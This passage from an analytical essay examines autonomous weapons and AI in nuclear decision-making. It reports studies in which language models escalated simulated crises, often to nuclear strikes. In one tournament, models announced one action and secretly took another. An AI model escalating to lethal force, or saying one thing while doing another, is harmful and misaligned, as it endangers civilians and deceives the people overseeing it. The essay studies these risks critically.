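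The mother's case depends less on compassion than it seems to. The soldier needs to understand that she is frightened, which is different from caring about her, and a machine that could recognise toy guns and frightened parents would also hold its fire. The argument about the dictator is stronger, because although engineers could build a robot that refuses unlawful orders, a dictator would presumably choose one that obeys them.

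Some of Arkin's own evidence suggests that feeling restrains soldiers. He cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, only 15% of whom had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned these figures. Arkin also worries about "numbed killing" by drone operators in Nevada, whose distance from their targets makes it easier to forget that they are killing people. He expects this detachment to make atrocities harder to prevent. He answers that a robot has no lust for revenge to restrain, which is true, but the person giving its orders may have one.

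Evidence could settle much of this disagreement. Suppose soldiers at checkpoints wrongly fire on 6 of every 1,000 civilian cars, and a machine on 2. The machine is safer for each car. But if machines make checkpoints so cheap to run that an army stops four times as many cars, it will wrongly fire on 8 for every 6 that soldiers would have fired on. A full comparison would also have to include the massacres that soldiers refused to carry out, which are hard to count. Arkin had no such figures for robots, and wrote that it was too early to tell whether his project would succeed.

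The argument from dignity would apply even to a machine that never fired on the wrong car, so evidence could not settle it. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch argued that an autonomous weapon cannot respect human dignity, because it reduces people to data and can't understand the value of the life it takes. The Scholars Strategy Network (2017) describes a similar objection, that human life is too valuable for a machine ever to "decide" to end it.

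Critics can reply that a mortar shell doesn't understand the value of life either, although a person aims it. A driver approaching the checkpoint would probably still prefer a 0.2% risk from a machine to a 0.6% risk from a person who understands what her life is worth. So it is hard to believe that dignity matters more than lives no matter how many are at stake, but dignity could be a good reason to prefer the soldier if the risks were about equal.

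The two sides disagree less about policy than about philosophy. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin called a ban premature and suggested there might even be a duty to use robots if they killed fewer civilians. But he supported a moratorium until such weapons could meet international standards, and said he was "not averse" to a ban.

### Five missiles

People who want a human in charge of nuclear weapons often cite Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a Soviet command centre on 26 September 1983. A satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov's job was to pass such warnings up the chain of command. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

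In later interviews he gave several reasons for his decision:

- A real first strike would involve far more than five missiles.
- The warning system was new, and he didn't fully trust it.
- The alert had passed the system's many checks suspiciously easily.
- Operators who were looking for missiles separately had not seen any.

He also told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". In 2013 he told the BBC that he had never been sure and had put the odds at about even.

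A rule-following system might have done worse or better, depending on the rule. Petrov said the protocol required him to rely on the computer, which rated the alert as highly reliable. A program that followed this protocol would have reported an attack, but one that waited for ground radar to confirm the launch would have been right without any gut feeling.

A program could also have used the number of missiles to judge the alarm. Suppose that on any shift there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of a real attack, which the satellite was certain to detect, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. An alarm would then be real about 9% of the time. Suppose also that only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. The chance that this alarm was real falls to about 0.2%. The numbers are invented, but the calculation follows Petrov's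 first reason, and it works even if nobody has thought of sunlight on clouds as a cause of false alarms.

Even with a correct probability, the program would have needed an objective to decide what to do. If that objective was never to let an attack go unanswered, the program would have reported the alarm even at a 0.2% chance of attack. Petrov apparently thought the odds were even and still called the alarm false, which makes sense if he thought starting a war by mistake would be much worse than failing to report a real attack. A designer could write that value judgement into a program, but the people who write rules for nuclear deterrence may not share it.

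His account can't show whether the gut feeling led him to his reasons or merely summed them up. It is also uncertain whether he prevented a war, because his superiors might have waited for radar too. And his story is famous because he was right. Twenty-five days earlier, a Soviet pilot had obeyed an order to shoot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner they believed was descending to attack them, although the ship's computer had correctly recorded that it was climbing. This is the kind of error Arkin hopes robots will avoid.

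### Language models in charge of nuclear weapons

Researchers can put language models in charge of imaginary countries, though they can't rerun 1983 with a machine in Petrov's place. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of a model led eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from opening negotiations to launching a nuclear attack. The researchers scored these actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear strikes. They ran each of three scenarios ten times with each of five models.

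All five models escalated at first, even when the scenario began peacefully, and some did so suddenly. GPT-3.5, the worst of the commercial models, went from an average daily escalation score of 10 to 26 in the peaceful scenario, and nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of its actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. In a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm, they made up about 7% of actions, and one of its explanations was "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now far out of date, but the comparison still suggests that training made the difference, since none of them had human feelings.

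Rivera and colleagues also cite Emery (2021), who found that heavily automated war games were more likely to lead to nuclear use. Emery thought players develop empathy when they are made to feel the weight of their decisions. But there may be simpler ways to restrain a language model. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the peaceful scenario with one small model. Asking it to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. Making its choice of words less random cut the score by 48%. However, Elbaum and Panter didn't measure whether the countries achieved their other goals, so a government that ignored an invasion could have scored very well.

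The results that have caused the most alarm come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three models, all since superseded, played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes an accident replaced a player's action with a more extreme one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

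At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of games. This is how often each model crossed three thresholds:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one game) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two games, both through accidents) |

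No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing. The other side de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

Payne suggests that the models may lack human fear. Kennedy and Khrushchev were frightened during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and people's horror of nuclear war may come partly from images of Hiroshima. He also suggests that the models may have learned from Cold War writers who treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable, or that the human taboo against using nuclear weapons may be weaker than it looks, because no crisis has yet put enough pressure on it.

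A lack of fear can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 behaved very differently depending on whether there was a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. It presumably had no more fear without the deadline than with it. And if models have functional emotions, they may have something that works like fear or desperation after all.

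The rules also rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. Deaths did not count towards victory, which is another example of the omitted term problem. A human player trying to win might also have escalated. Payne's tournament had no human players, but he cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

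A larger study found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, about half of them crises in which a country had to decide how far to escalate. In those crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

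The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because a risk that looks negligible for one decision can become alarming over a long crisis. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together had about 31 chances to use a nuclear weapon. If each chance carried an independent 2% risk, 47% of games would include nuclear use (1 − 0.98³¹). That is still only half the rate Payne found, but his scoring rules may explain much of the difference.

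The models in the larger study were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of the escalation cases. In 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. These models therefore lack the consistency that gives mechanical prediction its advantage. However, the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often. Models chose nuclear threats or strikes in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, a difference that may reflect bias or the countries' actual policies.

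The study had no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether the models were more reckless than people. It also allowed only fixed options, and models sometimes rejected all of them when allowed to.

### Deciding and choosing

Some critics would object to a machine making these decisions however well it performed. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished between deciding and choosing. He argued that computers can decide, because deciding is calculation, but that choosing requires judgement, which can take account of things that can't be calculated, including emotions. He concluded that computers ought not to do certain tasks, even if they can.

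One reply is that someone has already made the choice by the time the machine calculates. If a checkpoint robot fires whenever it is at least 95% sure that a car contains a bomb, its designers have chosen to accept that up to one in 20 of the cars it fires on may be harmless. On this view, there is still a choice, and Weizenbaum's distinction helps us identify whom to question about it. But the designers chose a policy for cars in general, and nobody considered this particular driver. A soldier might notice a child's drawing in the window and give it a weight that nobody had specified beforehand. However, a tired soldier who fires because he is following a checklist is hardly choosing in Weizenbaum's sense either.

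Carissa Véliz made a more direct argument about feeling in "Moral Zombies" (2021). It goes roughly like this:

1. To understand what it means to hurt someone, you need to know from experience what pain is like.
2. An algorithm feels nothing, so its "values" are only items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance.
3. Something that can't value anything can't act for moral reasons.
4. An algorithm therefore can't be a moral agent or be accountable for what it does.

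The first step is open to doubt. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, yet they can still understand that it is wrong to hurt others. Véliz could answer that these people have felt other kinds of suffering, while an algorithm has felt none. Psychopathic offenders also seem to know more about right and wrong than their conduct suggests, though they feel pain themselves. The second step assumes that no AI system feels anything. That is probably true of a formula but harder to establish for a language model.

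Even if Véliz is right, her argument doesn't rule out using such machines. We already use smoke alarms, which aren't moral agents either. But a person has to supply the moral understanding, which is difficult if the machine acts before anyone has noticed a moral problem. In *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?* (2026), the bioethicist Larry Churchill argues that an AI system could be very good at reasoning about ethics but fail to recognise an ethical issue when one came up, because recognising it also takes emotion, imagination and habit. He doesn't rule out that AI systems could develop this ability, but sees no reason to assume that they would then use it for good.

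### Who answers for a death?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Suppose the checkpoint robot kills a family. The programmers may have warned the army that it would make mistakes, and the commander didn't choose the target and couldn't have predicted the robot's decision. Punishing the robot would be pointless. This lack of anyone to hold responsible has become known as the responsibility gap.

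Arkin replies that robots are not moral agents, so a human must always bear responsibility for them, as for any other weapon. A commander who uses a robot knowing that he can't predict its behaviour can be held responsible for that decision, much like someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park. The law could also name a responsible officer in advance. But that would guarantee only that somebody takes the blame, even if the officer had been given false test results and didn't deserve it.

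The size of the gap depends on how much the machine chooses. In Jacobin's interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow discusses a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians at a petrol station in the summer of 2026. Press reports called it fully autonomous, but he wasn't convinced. The drone looked for propane tanks, but people had chosen both the type of target and the petrol station. On that description, it is not hard to say who should answer for the deaths. Sparrow is also not very worried about an anti-tank mine that can distinguish a tank from a tractor. He still wants a ban on autonomous weapons, because he expects armies to let machines make more and more of the decisions about targets.

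The political theorist Elke Schwarz thinks that naming a responsible officer misses what responsibility means. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), she traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return. For her, being responsible means answering to other people, including those subjected to force, and treating them as human beings instead of data points. She therefore objects to "responsible AI" programmes that mainly check whether a weapon complies with the law, since what is lawful isn't always ethical.

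Ordinary war often fails to meet this standard. A gunner who shells a village from 20 kilometres away seldom answers to the people who live there. Schwarz could accept this and say that machines will make a bad situation worse. Her argument would then be about the direction war is taking, and would give no particular reason to prefer the gunner to a more accurate machine.

Pope Leo XIV took a similar position in October 2026, when he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* in Catholic World News. Governments largely agree about nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans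 will stay in control of decisions to use these weapons.

Such promises cover the final decision, but a machine can influence that decision long before anyone makes it. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials who come to depend on an AI adviser may carry out its proposals with little thought, effectively leaving it in charge. Doctors sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis because an AI system gave a different one and cited a source, even though they weren't under the pressure of a possible missile attack. Petrov could overrule his computer partly because he had other evidence and a few minutes to think.

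A disputed case from 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish a machine's role. Early in the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026), press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, whose Maven system helped the US military to strike targets, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.
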